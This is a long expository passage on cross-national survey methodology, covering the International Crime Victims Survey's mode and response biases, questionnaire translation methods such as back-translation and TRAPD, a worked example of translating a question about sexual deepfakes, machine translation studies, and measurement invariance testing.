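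Consumer fraud is closer to the scams that AI now assists. Interviewers asked whether someone selling goods or services had cheated the respondent on quantity or quality in the past year. The average was 11 per cent, but rates ranged from under 2 per cent in Japan to 26 per cent in Estonia, with Greece at 25 and Bulgaria at 23. Van Dijk and colleagues link high rates to large informal economies, where consumer protection tends to be weaker.

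However, respondents decided for themselves whether they had been cheated, and some may call cheating what others would call a bad bargain. Estonia's rate was above 25 per cent in four successive rounds, so it was probably not a fluke, but a lasting difference in what Estonians call cheating could also explain it. Hong Kong offers somewhat better evidence, because its rates were below average for every other type of crime, yet 22 per cent of respondents there reported consumer fraud. A general reluctance to talk to interviewers could not explain both results.

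The trends are probably the survey's strongest finding. In 15 developed countries with at least four rounds of data, crime peaked in the mid-1990s on average and then fell, and nearly all followed a similar curve. Most countries had kept the same questions and interview method, which should have removed much of each country's own bias from comparisons over time.

### Why sexual offences compared badly

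For sexual offences, interviewers asked whether anyone had grabbed, touched or assaulted the respondent for sexual reasons "in a really offensive way". Unlike the burglary question, this one required respondents to judge the act as well as remember it. Respondents in 2004–05 could have had in mind anything from an unwanted touch on a bus to rape.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain that views of what sexual behaviour is unacceptable differ between countries. Women in more equal societies, such as Sweden, reported more incidents, perhaps because they are more willing to mention minor ones. Dedicated surveys of violence against women, which use longer questionnaires, found that partner violence was most common in developing countries, which seems to conflict with the ICVS results. National rates also fluctuated between rounds, and the organisers suspected that media campaigns had temporarily raised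 awareness.

The organisers responded by publishing rates only for sexual assaults, meaning rape, attempted rape and indecent assault, because they thought culture probably affects the reporting of the gravest incidents less. This left very few cases. On average, 0.6 per cent of women reported an assault in the past year, with 1.4 per cent in the United States and 0.0 per cent in Hungary and Mexico. The American rate had been 0.4 per cent in the previous round. In a sample of about 1,000 women, that is a rise from about four women to fourteen, so chance may account for some of the jumps that the organisers attributed to publicity.

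In 1992 van Dijk tried to test whether high rates simply reflected greater sensitivity. If they did, he reasoned, countries with many reported incidents should have a smaller proportion of serious ones, because sensitive respondents would add mostly minor cases. The data did not show this. But the test assumes that women everywhere are equally willing to disclose serious assaults, which is also in doubt.

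Differences in language also make the rates hard to compare. In developing countries, past-year rates for sexual incidents ranged from under 1 per cent in the Philippines and Argentina to 7 per cent in India and 8.4 per cent in Nigeria. Alvazzi del Frate and van Kesteren warn that words such as "incident", "assault" and "crime" may mean different things in different languages, and that the question about sexual incidents brings to mind many kinds of events instead of one type of crime. A question about sexual deepfakes can describe the act more exactly, but people would still find it hard to tell a stranger about something sexual and humiliating.

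### Telephone, face to face, paper or online

In 2007 the organisers believed that the interview method made little difference if the fieldwork was equally good. Experiments in the Netherlands and Slovenia had found similar victimisation rates by telephone and face to face. Older American tests had found that people reported more crimes to interviewers in central telephone facilities than to other interviewers, but the organisers attributed this to better supervision.

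Results from the next round contradicted this view. In 2010, with money from the European Commission, researchers ran pilot surveys in Canada, Denmark, England and Wales, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, with some respondents answering online and some by telephone. Van Dijk reports in *The International Crime Victims Survey 1988-2010* that the combined rate for ten crimes was about 5 percentage points higher online than by telephone in five of the six countries. Few people responded online (only 3 per cent in Canada), particularly when researchers drew the sample from a register.

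There were two possible explanations. Victims may have been keener than others to fill in an online questionnaire about crime, which would be a selection effect. Or the same people may answer differently on a screen than on the telephone, which would be a measurement effect. Weighting can correct much of a selection effect if researchers know enough about the people who didn't respond, but it can't correct a measurement effect.

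*Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Statistics Netherlands separated selection bias from measurement bias. The agency randomly assigned about 8,800 people to four versions of the Dutch crime survey.

| How people answered | Response rate | Victims of any crime in the past 12 months | Offences per 100 people | Measurement effect on offences, relative to face to face |
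|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 61% | 26.5% | 41.6 | – |
| Telephone | 45% | 22.7% | 35.3 | −4.6 |
| Paper | 49% | 28.2% | 50.8 | +12.8 |
| Online | 29% | 32.0% | 56.2 | +15.7 |

Online respondents reported 14.6 more offences per 100 people than face-to-face respondents. To split this gap for the last column, Buelens and colleagues had to estimate what the kind of people who answer face-to-face surveys would have said online. Interviewers went back to the whole sample four to eight weeks later, including people who had not responded the first time, and repeated the main crime questions, mostly in person.

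The researchers then reweighted the online respondents to resemble the people with internet access in this second round, matching them on the repeated crime answers and age, among other things. This raised the online figure from 56.2 to 59.9 offences, compared with 44.2 for face-to-face respondents with internet access. The difference of 15.7 is the measurement effect, because it compares similar people answering in different ways. Including people without internet access, whom an online survey cannot reach and who reported fewer offences, lowers the face-to-face figure from 44.2 to 41.6.

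The selection effects were small and partly cancelled each other out, so most of the gap came from how people answered. The opposite was true for employment in the same experiment. Online respondents were 9 percentage points more likely to have a job than face-to-face respondents, and about 8 of those points came from who responded and who had internet access. Within one survey, the mode can therefore bias one question through who takes part and another through how people answer.

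For the share of people who had been victims of any crime, the evidence is a little weaker. The online rate was 5.6 points above the face-to-face rate, and the estimated measurement effect was 3.8 points, which on its own is not statistically significant. The telephone rate was 3.8 points below, and that difference came entirely from measurement. (Van Dijk's summary of the experiment puts paper below face to face as well, but the published figures put it above.)

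Nobody knows which survey mode is most accurate. Buelens and colleagues chose face-to-face interviews as the benchmark because this mode reaches the most people, and did not claim that it always gets the most accurate answers. People may admit more when no interviewer is listening. They may also rush through an online form and count things they shouldn't, which is the explanation van Dijk relays.

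The effect is large enough to distort comparisons between countries. If one country had surveyed this Dutch population online and another had surveyed it by telephone, they would have published rates of 32.0 and 22.7 per cent for the same amount of crime, and the first would have looked about 40 per cent worse. The Dutch difference cannot be used to correct other countries' figures, because the American tests found that telephone interviews could raise the count. Each country would have to measure its own mode effect. A single survey round may be enough for this. Buelens and colleagues got similar results when they ignored the second round and only weighted the first with official records such as age, income and household size, though they caution that this may not hold for other surveys.

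For the 2010 round, Van Dijk therefore left out the online results and warned that the telephone rates might be somewhat too low. He wrote that Estonia's high rates might be partly due to face-to-face interviews, and Switzerland's to the half of its sample that answered online.

### The critics and the organisers' replies

Many people disliked their country's ranking in the 1989 survey. Officials in Canada and Spain were appalled by their high crime rates, while Americans found theirs unbelievably low. Van Dijk accepted that much of the criticism of the survey's methods was well founded, but answered that no critic had seriously undermined any country's rating for the main types of crime. He said that many of the surprises were explained by differences between countries in the share of people living in cities.

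He considered low response the worst flaw. In the first round, interviewers got interviews with only 30 per cent of the people they tried to reach in West Germany, and 37 per cent in the United States and Belgium. In later pilots in the United States, Belgium and Italy, skilled interviewers called back people who had refused, which raised response rates to over half. But by 2004–05 the average response rate had fallen back to 51 per cent, and it was only 27 per cent in the United States.

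A low response rate could bias victimisation rates in either direction. Missing people who are often out lowers the rate, because they are more exposed to crime, while missing people who refuse may raise it, because they may have fewer crimes to report. Van Dijk and colleagues reported several tests of these effects. Among people reached at the first attempt, 15 per cent had been victims, compared with 16 per cent of those who took seven or more attempts. Across 30 countries, the correlation between response rates and victimisation rates was 0.04. In Finland, where many young people had only a mobile phone, adding 500 of them to the landline sample raised the overall rate from 11.2 to 12.6 per cent.

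These tests make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. The first provides no evidence about people who were never interviewed. The second is weak because it covered only 30 countries, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.4. Real differences in crime between countries could also hide an effect of response rates. The Finnish test is the most convincing because it included people the survey had missed, though it covers only one country and one kind of gap.

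Others objected that the samples were too small. Van Dijk replied that 2,000 people were enough to rate countries crudely by the main crimes, and that a global survey with much larger samples was unaffordable. With a sample that size, the 90 per cent confidence interval for a crime affecting 5 per cent of people runs from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish Estonia from Japan on consumer fraud, but not to rank countries whose rates differ by half a percentage point.

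The ICVS also had to be better for comparing countries than existing national surveys. The criminologist James Lynch, whom van Dijk and colleagues cite, judged its results more comparable across nations. A good national survey usually gives better data about its own country, however, so a government that wants to know how much crime it has may need a different survey from a researcher who wants to compare ten countries.

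### The European survey that did not happen

The European Union planned to replace the ICVS within its borders with a survey by its statistical office, Eurostat. In 2009 statistical authorities in 17 member states tested a draft questionnaire. A detailed section on sexual and domestic violence took up about a third of the interview, and many respondents refused to answer it. The Slovak report noted that "many respondents were significantly disgusted and disappointed".

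The pilots also showed how hard it would be to use one survey mode in every country. Hungary, Slovakia and Cyprus had too few household telephones, Germany wanted a postal questionnaire and France preferred to interview in person. Telephone interviews would be cheaper, however, at about €26 each on average compared with €67 for face-to-face interviews. In their report to Eurostat, van Dijk and colleagues concluded that it might not be possible to standardise the mode fully, and recommended telephone interviews wherever possible.

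The European Commission proposed a law for the survey in 2011, with a budget of €12 million and samples of 3,000 to 10,000 people per country. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in September 2012. Its rapporteur, the British Conservative Timothy Kirkhope, reportedly doubted that the survey would add much to existing national ones. He also noted that it would not be fully standardised, because some countries, notably France and Ireland, refused to include questions on domestic violence or sexual abuse.

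Van Dijk admitted that the second objection had some merit but called the rejection "a grave political mistake". He argued that without a common survey, Europeans would have only police figures, which make Scandinavia look like the most crime-ridden part of the Union and Romania and Bulgaria the safest. He proposed a cheaper telephone survey of about 3,000 people per country. It would keep a few broad questions on violence but leave partner violence to a separate survey that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was then carrying out with more confidential interviews.

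The ICVS had become smaller and less uniform. Only 12 countries had comparable results from around 2010, and van Dijk described funding the survey worldwide as a huge challenge. In Azerbaijan, Moldova and Tajikistan, interviewers used a cheap three-minute version with no more than ten questions. But each sample had only 1,000 people, so Tajikistan's published robbery rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to about one respondent.

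## Translating questions so that they keep their meaning

Using the same list of acts in every country, as the International Crime Victims Survey does, makes rates comparable only if the translated questions still describe those acts. If one country's translation describes something slightly different, its rate will be wrong, and the error won't be visible in the published percentages.

### What a translation has to keep

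People answer a question about harm by checking whether something they remember matches the description. A translation therefore has to describe the same act and keep the same threshold for what counts. It should also keep the social tone, because a question that sounds like a police form or a joke may discourage truthful answers. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, add that the question format and the range of possible answers should stay as close to the original as the language allows.

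Large surveys can contain translation mistakes. In 1985 the German version of the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, mistranslated a question about taking part in demonstrations. Austria copied the German text, including the mistake, so researchers could not compare either country's answers to that question with those from other countries.

A translation that shifts the threshold between answer options is harder to spot. Mohler and colleagues describe an analysis of five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. The answer option "fair" was translated inconsistently, which changed how answers were distributed across the scale. Two people in the same state of health could therefore choose different answers because of the translation.

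A correct translation can also use words respondents don't know or change whom a question covers. The European Social Survey (ESS), a long-running survey of attitudes across Europe, once asked how often people used herbal remedies. One country's translators wrote "phytotherapie", and an independent assessor passed it as correct, although most respondents probably didn't know the word. For another ESS question, about employees who pretend to be sick, the literal equivalent of "employees" in one language covered only administrative staff, so the team had to write "employees and workers".

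### Back-translation and its blind spots

Many projects still check translated questionnaires by back-translation. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, trace the method to the psychologist Richard Brislin in 1970. One translator translates the questionnaire into the new language, and a second translates it back. The researchers compare the two versions in the original language and correct the translation where they differ. This lets a researcher who reads no Urdu check an Urdu questionnaire.

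Behr and Hanke give examples from a European survey. An English question gave "campaigning" as an example of work for a charity. The German translation came back into English as "election campaigning", which correctly revealed a mistake in the German. "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looked fine, but the German used "depressiv", which suggests an illness more than a bad mood. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looked alarming even though the German translation was sound.

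Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When she had other people compare the original and the back-translation again, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the translations directly and found that back-translation had caught some real problems, but had also raised many false alarms and missed many other problems.

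One reason is that a competent back-translator, given a clumsy or ambiguous phrase, writes the sensible English sentence she infers was behind it, which hides the fault. Very literal translations also come back close to the original. "Phytotherapie" would probably return as "herbal medicine" and pass, so the check tends to favour wording that respondents may not understand.

Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back-translation and advise researchers to examine the translated text itself. This requires someone who reads the language and understands surveys. A small team studying deepfake abuse in 15 countries may not have such a person for every language. For them, back-translation is better than no check, as long as they don't treat a match with the original as proof that the translation kept its meaning.

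### The team method

Many large surveys now use TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a method that the survey methodologist Janet Harkness set out in 2003 and the ESS adopted.

The work begins with the English text, before any of these. Dorer (2022) argues in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* that developing the right questions matters more for comparability than translating them. For its eleventh round, the ESS interviewed people about draft questions in Austria, Hungary and Britain, ran online tests in Lithuania and Britain, and piloted the questionnaire in Austria and Britain. While the English could still change, translators also tried the draft in Italian and, less thoroughly, in German and Polish. Dorer (2011) describes this step in *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)*. Question writers can avoid some translation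 problems by following the standard advice that Metheney and Yehle (2024) summarise in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*: sentences under 16 words, active verbs, specific terms and no metaphors.

Once the English questionnaire is final, at least two translators independently translate all of it. Countries that share a language can instead split the questionnaire, with the translators taking alternate blocks of four or five questions so that each sees every topic. Dorer wants translators to work into their mother tongue and live in the country concerned, and recommends that at least one be an experienced professional.

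The translators then go through the text question by question with a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work. Because they discuss the wording aloud, they are more likely to notice phrases that would sound unnatural in speech. An adjudicator, often the survey's national coordinator, settles any unresolved issues. The team then tests the translation on members of the public and revises it. Throughout the process, the team records problems and decisions so that an analyst who later finds a strange result can check whether the wording explains it.

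Mohler and colleagues say this costs no more than other approaches, because a faster and better review offsets the second translator's fee. That is plausible for the European Social Survey (ESS), where translation is a tiny part of the budget, but less so for a short survey in twenty languages. According to its *Translation* page, the ESS requires a version in each language that at least 5 per cent of the population speak as their first. Speakers of less common languages may have to answer in a second language or not take part.

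The pretest often includes cognitive interviews, in which a small number of people answer a question and then explain what they took it to mean and how they arrived at their answer. The Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines*, written for surveys of disability, recommend such testing for every translated version. The interviews reveal problems that the review meeting can't, because everyone there already knows what the question is supposed to mean.

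Researchers in Germany ran a similar study online with more people. They asked people how much pollution had affected their neighbourhood, and then what area they had been thinking of. When the question used "Nachbarschaft", the most literal translation, 8 per cent mentioned their neighbours. Nobody did when it used "Wohngegend", the area where one lives. In Britain, 1 per cent of people asked the English question mentioned their neighbours, so the less literal word came closer to the English result.

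### A question about fabricated sexual images

Suppose a team has to translate this draft question into French and German: "In the past 12 months, has anyone shared an intimate deepfake of you without your consent?" The three difficult terms look easy to translate because each has an established equivalent.

The European Union's AI Act, which is equally authentic in all the Union's official languages, uses "Deepfake" in German, "hypertrucage" in French and "ultrasuplantación" in Spanish. One French translator might choose "hypertrucage" because it is official, while another might object that "trucage" makes people think of film tricks and that hardly anyone uses the longer word in conversation. In Spanish, "suplantación" usually means impersonation, so a woman in Madrid might think of somebody opening an account in her name. German respondents would get the English word, which some of them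 won't know. Back-translation wouldn't reveal these problems, because all three terms would be translated back as "deepfake".

No better noun will solve this, so the reviewer raises the problem with the people who wrote the English question. They replace "deepfake" with a description, "a fake photo or video", which also means respondents don't have to guess whether AI made it.

"Intimate" becomes "intime" in French and "intim" in German, but the two words differ slightly in meaning. A "journal intime" is a private diary, while the German "Intimbereich" is the genital area. A French respondent might therefore count a picture of herself asleep on a sofa that a German would leave out. The team decides to name what the picture shows instead. In French, "naked" is "nu" for a man and "nue" for a woman, but "sans vêtements" (without clothes) works for everybody.

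The French and German versions of the EU's data protection law use "consentement" and "Einwilligung" for "consent". These words, especially the German one, sound like language from an official form, and someone whose classmate has shared a fake nude of her is unlikely to think in those terms. "Accord" and "Erlaubnis" are plainer. In all three languages, "your" can also refer to several people, so a respondent might count her family's permission. A note to the translators should explain that only her own permission counts.

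| English draft | French, first version | German, first version | French, revised | German, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepfake | hypertrucage | Deepfake | une fausse photo ou vidéo | ein gefälschtes Foto oder Video |
| intimate | intime | intim | sans vêtements ou dans une situation sexuelle | nackt oder in einer sexuellen Situation |
| without your consent | sans votre consentement | ohne Ihre Einwilligung | sans votre accord | ohne Ihre Erlaubnis |

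The revised wording still needs a pretest. Interviewers could read the question to a dozen people in each country and ask what picture came to mind. They would then describe pictures, such as a woman in underwear or a clothed woman embracing a man, and ask whether each one counts. They would not need to ask about anyone's own experience. If the French participants count the woman in underwear and the Germans don't, "sans vêtements" and "nackt" set different thresholds, and the team has to choose different words or add an example to both versions. For a survey of teenagers, the team would also switch from the formal "vous" and "Sie" to "tu" and "du".

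Finally, the documentation should record that the team deliberately narrowed "intimate" to nudity and sexual situations. Otherwise, someone may later compare the French rate with one from a national survey that asked about "images intimes", as if they measured the same thing. Surveys in countries where pictures of clothed women can also endanger them would need a separate question about those pictures.

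### What translation does to answers

Bad wording does not always change the results. Researchers in Germany took draft translations of questions from the International Social Survey Programme and revised them separately by team review and by back-translation. The team review removed all 29 problems in the drafts, while back-translation removed seven. The researchers then ran a web survey with 15 of the questions, randomly giving each person one version or the other. Answers differed significantly for five questions, and only one of those differences could clearly be traced to a leftover mistake.

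That is reassuring about attitude questions, but less so about rare harms. Each version had just under 500 respondents, which would usually be too few to detect a wording that raised the reported rate of some abuse from 4 to 6 per cent.

People can also understand two translations differently yet give about the same answers on average. In a question about limiting immigration to protect "our national way of life", one German version used the word for "culture" and the other used the word for "way of living". When researchers asked people what they had in mind, those who saw "culture" more often mentioned language and basic values, while those who saw "way of living" more often gave replies that missed the point. Both kinds of reply were associated with greater hostility to immigration, which may be why the average answers were similar.

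*The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties* (Tsai, Lechner and colleagues, 2026) gives more cause for concern. In this study, 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translated the same English questionnaire into German, and about 250 people answered each of the 32 versions. The average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Some of that variation is chance, because even when two groups of 250 people answer an identical question, their averages will differ by up to about 0.18 standard deviations 19 times out of 20. Social scientists who translated from scratch were more likely than the professionals to produce versions with outlying results.

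All these respondents answered in German. In an ordinary international survey, each country has one questionnaire, so the translator's habits affect that country's score. A small gap between two countries' scores may therefore be no larger than the gap that two translations would produce within the same country.

The evidence is clearest for tests with right answers, where researchers can see whether translation made an item easier or harder. Israeli universities use an entrance test that candidates can take in Hebrew or in a Russian translation. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared Hebrew and Russian speakers of equal ability on the test's verbal items. The two groups had different chances of success on 34 per cent of the items. The figure was 65 per cent for analogies, where the differences mostly favoured the Russian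 speakers, and 45 per cent for sentence completions. The main causes were changes in word difficulty, format or content, and topics that were more familiar in one culture.

Translation probably affected analogies most because they depend on a few isolated words, and it is very hard to find words in two languages that match in both meaning and familiarity. Sentence completion also has a grammatical problem, because in Turkish the missing part may come at the beginning, before the words the candidate needs to work out what is missing. Survey questions that ask people to apply a label, such as "Have you experienced image-based abuse?", are similar to analogies because their meaning depends on a single term. A question that describes the act gives respondents more context if the translator gets one word slightly wrong.

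Revising a shifted item often helps, but not always. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, Allalouf had translators and researchers rewrite 37 such items and gave them to candidates again. The gap between the languages shrank for 27 items, significantly so for 12, and grew for eight. Some of the improvement might have happened without the revisions, since items chosen for extreme results tend to give less extreme results the second time. Predicting which items will shift is even harder. Researchers in Kyrgyzstan asked bilingual judges which items of a scholarship test would work differently in Kyrgyz and Russian. The judges' predictions were only modestly related to the results, and for most types of item they could not consistently tell which group would benefit. Expert review therefore can't replace data from people who answered the translated questions.

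### Machine translation

In 2016 Mohler and colleagues advised against letting machines reduce human involvement in translating a questionnaire. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then. Four experiments, two in German and two in Russian, used questions from the ESS and the European Values Study. Researchers replaced some of the first drafts in TRAPD with post-edited machine translations, meaning ones that a human had corrected. After the team review, the final translations had about as few errors as those from human translators alone.

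In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no human correcting its output. They had it translate 26 deliberately difficult survey questions from English into German, using five different prompts, and compared the results with a translation by two translators and a reviewer. The model's translations were mostly close to the human one, especially when the prompt included earlier questions with their published translations.

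The mistakes that remained were typical of questionnaires. The model translated "extremely important" with "extrem", which often implies excess in German, where the human team had written "äußerst". It gave job titles only in the masculine, invented unidiomatic terms for grades of office worker, and left the English word "code" in instructions to interviewers. Five native speakers who knew survey translation compared the versions without being told which was which. They preferred the machine's version for five of the 26 questions, and unanimously chose the human one for only five. But their agreement was poor, so the result may reflect their differing tastes as much as the quality of the translations. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini and probably make fewer of these mistakes.

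*Questionnaires for Everyone* (2024) reports two online studies in which people translated short questionnaires with the help of machine translation and feedback from GPT-4. They translated a scale on attitudes to technology into German and a ten-item personality test into Portuguese. Their translations matched the quality of conventional ones.

Well-known questionnaires are an easy test of machine translation, though, because their published translations may have been in the model's training data. The ESS, for example, makes its German questionnaires public. Questions about nudification apps have no French or Hindi versions refined over decades for a model to draw on. The experiments also mostly involve German and other languages with plenty of text online, so they show little about how well a machine would translate the same question into Kyrgyz.

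Tsai and colleagues found that post-editing brought the answers closer to those from the official German translation and made the versions more alike. But when the editors missed a machine error, it pushed the results in the same direction whether they were professionals or social scientists. Twenty teams working from one machine draft could all keep the same misleading word for "intimate", and their agreement would look like evidence of a good translation. Researchers who translate safety tests for AI models by machine run the same risk.

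A simpler use of these models is to flag possible problems before anyone translates. Metheney and Yehle gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 282 English survey questions, 20 of them deliberately problematic, and asked for up to five aspects that would be hard to translate, in general or for readers in Spain or China. The models raised useful points about politeness, sensitive subjects and concepts that don't exist in the other culture. Because the prompt implied that there were difficulties, some of the warnings may have been false alarms, but those do little harm at this stage.

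Some researchers now use machines for most of the translation process. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, machine-translated its survey into several languages, with special prompts to handle gender in Spanish, French and Hindi. A second machine call translated everything back without access to the original, and one of the researchers read the result. Participants also rated the translation's quality, and the team compared each language's average rating with the English one. The back-translation has the limitations that Behr found. The ratings can reveal clumsy language, but participants who saw only one version couldn't tell whether it asked the same thing as the English. Comparing average ratings also assumes that Hindi and English speakers use a rating scale in the same way, the kind of assumption a translation check is supposed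 to test.

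## Measurement invariance and how it is tested

If a study measures something with several questions, researchers can partly test the assumption that Hindi and English speakers use the rating scale in the same way. They check whether the questions work similarly in both groups.

Measurement invariance is the condition that items relate to a latent variable in the same way in every group compared. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance allows two countries' scores to be compared but does not require them to be equal. According to a 2014 review that they cite, very few comparative studies in the social sciences tested for invariance before comparing groups, though the practice has since become more common.

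### A model of one answer

Suppose researchers want to compare how distressed the victims of sexual deepfakes are in two countries, A and B. They ask each victim how often in the past month she lost sleep over the picture, avoided going out because of it, and felt ashamed in front of other people. The answers run from 0 (never) to 4 (every day). Factor analysis, the usual method for such data, treats the answer to each question as

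x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is the latent level, in this case the victim's distress. The baseline τ (tau), usually called the intercept, is the average answer of people whose latent level is zero. The weight λ (lambda), usually called the loading, is how many points the answer rises when distress rises by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a noisy street that also kept her awake.

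Nobody can observe distress directly, so researchers have to choose a scale for it. They often set the average in one country to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and measure everybody else on that scale. They then estimate the weights from how strongly the answers are related. If distress causes both sleeplessness and shame, victims who report more of one will tend to report more of the other, and on this scale the covariance between the two answers equals the product of their weights. Three questions give three such products, which is just enough to solve for three weights. Two questions give only one product, so researchers normally need at least three questions to measure a latent variable.

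### Three levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires only that the same questions reflect the same latent variable in each country. It could fail here if families in country B kept their daughters indoors after such an incident, because "avoided going out" would then have little to do with distress. Even when it holds, weights and baselines may differ between countries, so Leitgöb and colleagues conclude that configural invariance alone doesn't permit any meaningful comparison of scores.

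Metric invariance also requires equal weights, so that a unit of distress has the same effect on the answers everywhere. Suppose that taking the picture down within a day lowers distress by one unit in both countries. If the weight of the sleep question is 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, answers to that question fall by 0.8 points in A and 0.4 in B, and a quick takedown looks half as effective in B. When the weights are equal, researchers can compare associations (covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients), as Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) note in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. They still can't compare averages.

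Comparing averages across countries requires scalar invariance, which means equal baselines as well as equal weights. This corresponds to van de Vijver's condition that a measure must have the same unit and the same zero point in both groups. Some researchers also test whether the errors vary equally in each country, but Leitgöb and colleagues say this does not affect which comparisons are allowed.

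A single unequal baseline can produce a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the sleep question has a weight of 0.8 in both countries but a baseline of 1.0 in country A and 1.4 in country B, perhaps because the translated phrase for "lost sleep" also covers going to bed late. The victims are equally distressed, with a latent average of 0 in each country, so the average answers are 1.0 and 1.4. A researcher who assumes that A's baseline also applies in B will solve

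1.4 = 1.0 + 0.8η

and get η = 0.5. She will report that victims in B are half a standard deviation more distressed, which is not true. The false gap is nearly twice as large as the national differences in perceived harm that Eaton and colleagues found for deepfakes.

The false gap is the difference in baselines divided by the question's weight, so a 0.4-point difference would produce a false gap of one unit if the weight were 0.4. If the researcher uses all three questions, each with a weight of 0.8, and the other two are sound, the false gap shrinks to about 0.17.

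### Questions with yes or no answers

Many questions about harm allow only yes or no. In the model for these questions, each person has an unobserved tendency to say yes, equal to λη + ε, and says yes when it exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold replaces the baseline but works in the opposite direction, since a higher threshold means fewer people say yes. Scalar invariance requires equal weights and thresholds across groups. For example, *Comparing food literacy by grade, sex, and food education exposure* defines it this way for a test of children's knowledge about food. A question with five ordered answers, like those about distress, has four thresholds, though researchers often treat such answers as ordinary numbers.

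Suppose the sleep question allows only yes or no and has a weight of 0.8 in both countries, but a threshold of 2.0 in country A and 1.6 in country B. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, a victim with a distress level of 0 has a 12 per cent chance of saying yes in A and a 17 per cent chance in B. An analyst who assumes equal thresholds will again find a gap of 0.5 units in distress between the countries.

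Thresholds can also change over time in the same people. *Measurement Invariance* (Van de Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of soldiers who answered questions about post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in the wars in Afghanistan or Iraq. The thresholds had moved so much that the researchers considered the two sets of scores virtually impossible to compare and recommended treating them as measures of separate constructs. Such shifts are a problem for any study that tracks victims' distress before and after AI-enabled abuse, and they are an exception to the rule that trends are safer to compare than levels.

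### How researchers run the test

Researchers fit a series of increasingly restricted models to the data from all the countries at once. The configural model lets every weight and baseline differ between countries. The metric model makes the weights equal, and the scalar model makes the baselines equal too but still lets the latent averages differ. If a model fits much worse than the one before it, the restriction it adds is probably false for at least one item.

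In the deepfake example, three questions in two countries give six average answers. The scalar model has to reproduce them with four numbers: three baselines and one gap in distress. Suppose that all the weights are 0.8, and that B's average answer is 0.4 points higher than A's for sleep but the same for the other two questions. A gap in distress would raise all three of B's average answers equally, so the best-fitting gap is 0.17 units, which raises each by 0.13 points. The test picks up the resulting errors in the model's difference between the two countries, which is 0.27 points too small for sleep and 0.13 points too large for each of the other questions.

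Researchers used to judge the mismatch with a chi-square test, which checks whether it is larger than chance would produce. With enough respondents, however, the test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, analysed the answers that 29,449 students aged 14 in 14 countries gave to 17 questions about civic knowledge in 1999. Requiring the thresholds to be equal raised the chi-square statistic by 11,375, where chance alone would have added about 208. They attributed part of the increase to the size of the samples.

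Most researchers now look at changes in fit indices instead. The most popular, the comparative fit index (CFI), normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model reproduces the data than one that treats the questions as unrelated. Researchers usually accept invariance if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 at each step. They may combine it with the RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity, and the SRMR, which summarises the differences between observed and modelled correlations. *Factor Structure and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Demand Control Support Model*, a study of a Swedish survey about work, gives a typical combined rule, under which a model fails if the CFI falls by 0.010 and either the RMSEA rises by 0.015 or the SRMR rises by 0.030 when testing weights or 0.010 when testing baselines.

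Other researchers use different limits. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allowed the CFI to fall by up to 0.02 for equal weights but only 0.01 for equal baselines. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that lacked invariance and reported in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* that a much stricter limit of 0.002 seemed to work well.

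The result can depend on the choice of cut-off. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) tested a scale of digital media and information literacy in the United States and Singapore. The CFI fell by 0.0032 when the researchers made the weights equal and by a further 0.0079 when they made the baselines equal. They concluded that the scale had scalar invariance, but it would have failed at both steps under the 0.002 limit.

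None of these cut-offs is right for every study. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) warn in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* that a fixed cut-off for model fit is valid only in settings similar to the simulations that produced it. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* reports that cut-offs from simulations with continuous data often work poorly when answers fall into a few ordered categories, as most survey answers do. Simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007) also showed that changes in the indices depend on the pattern of bias, so they don't reliably indicate its size. Groskurth and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data resembling their own and derive cut-offs from those. For a comparison of deepfake victims, it would also help to report how much the estimated gap between countries changes when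 the analyst relaxes the doubtful restrictions.

### When some items fail

Full invariance is rare in survey data. Researchers who don't find it often settle for partial invariance, in which some items keep equal weights and baselines while the others may differ. Leitgöb and colleagues trace the idea to work in 1989 and give the usual minimum as two fully equal items. Two are needed because the data can't show whether a single item was a bad choice, but two items can be checked against each other. Some simulation studies found that two weren't enough, while a detailed one from 2019 found that they were under various conditions.

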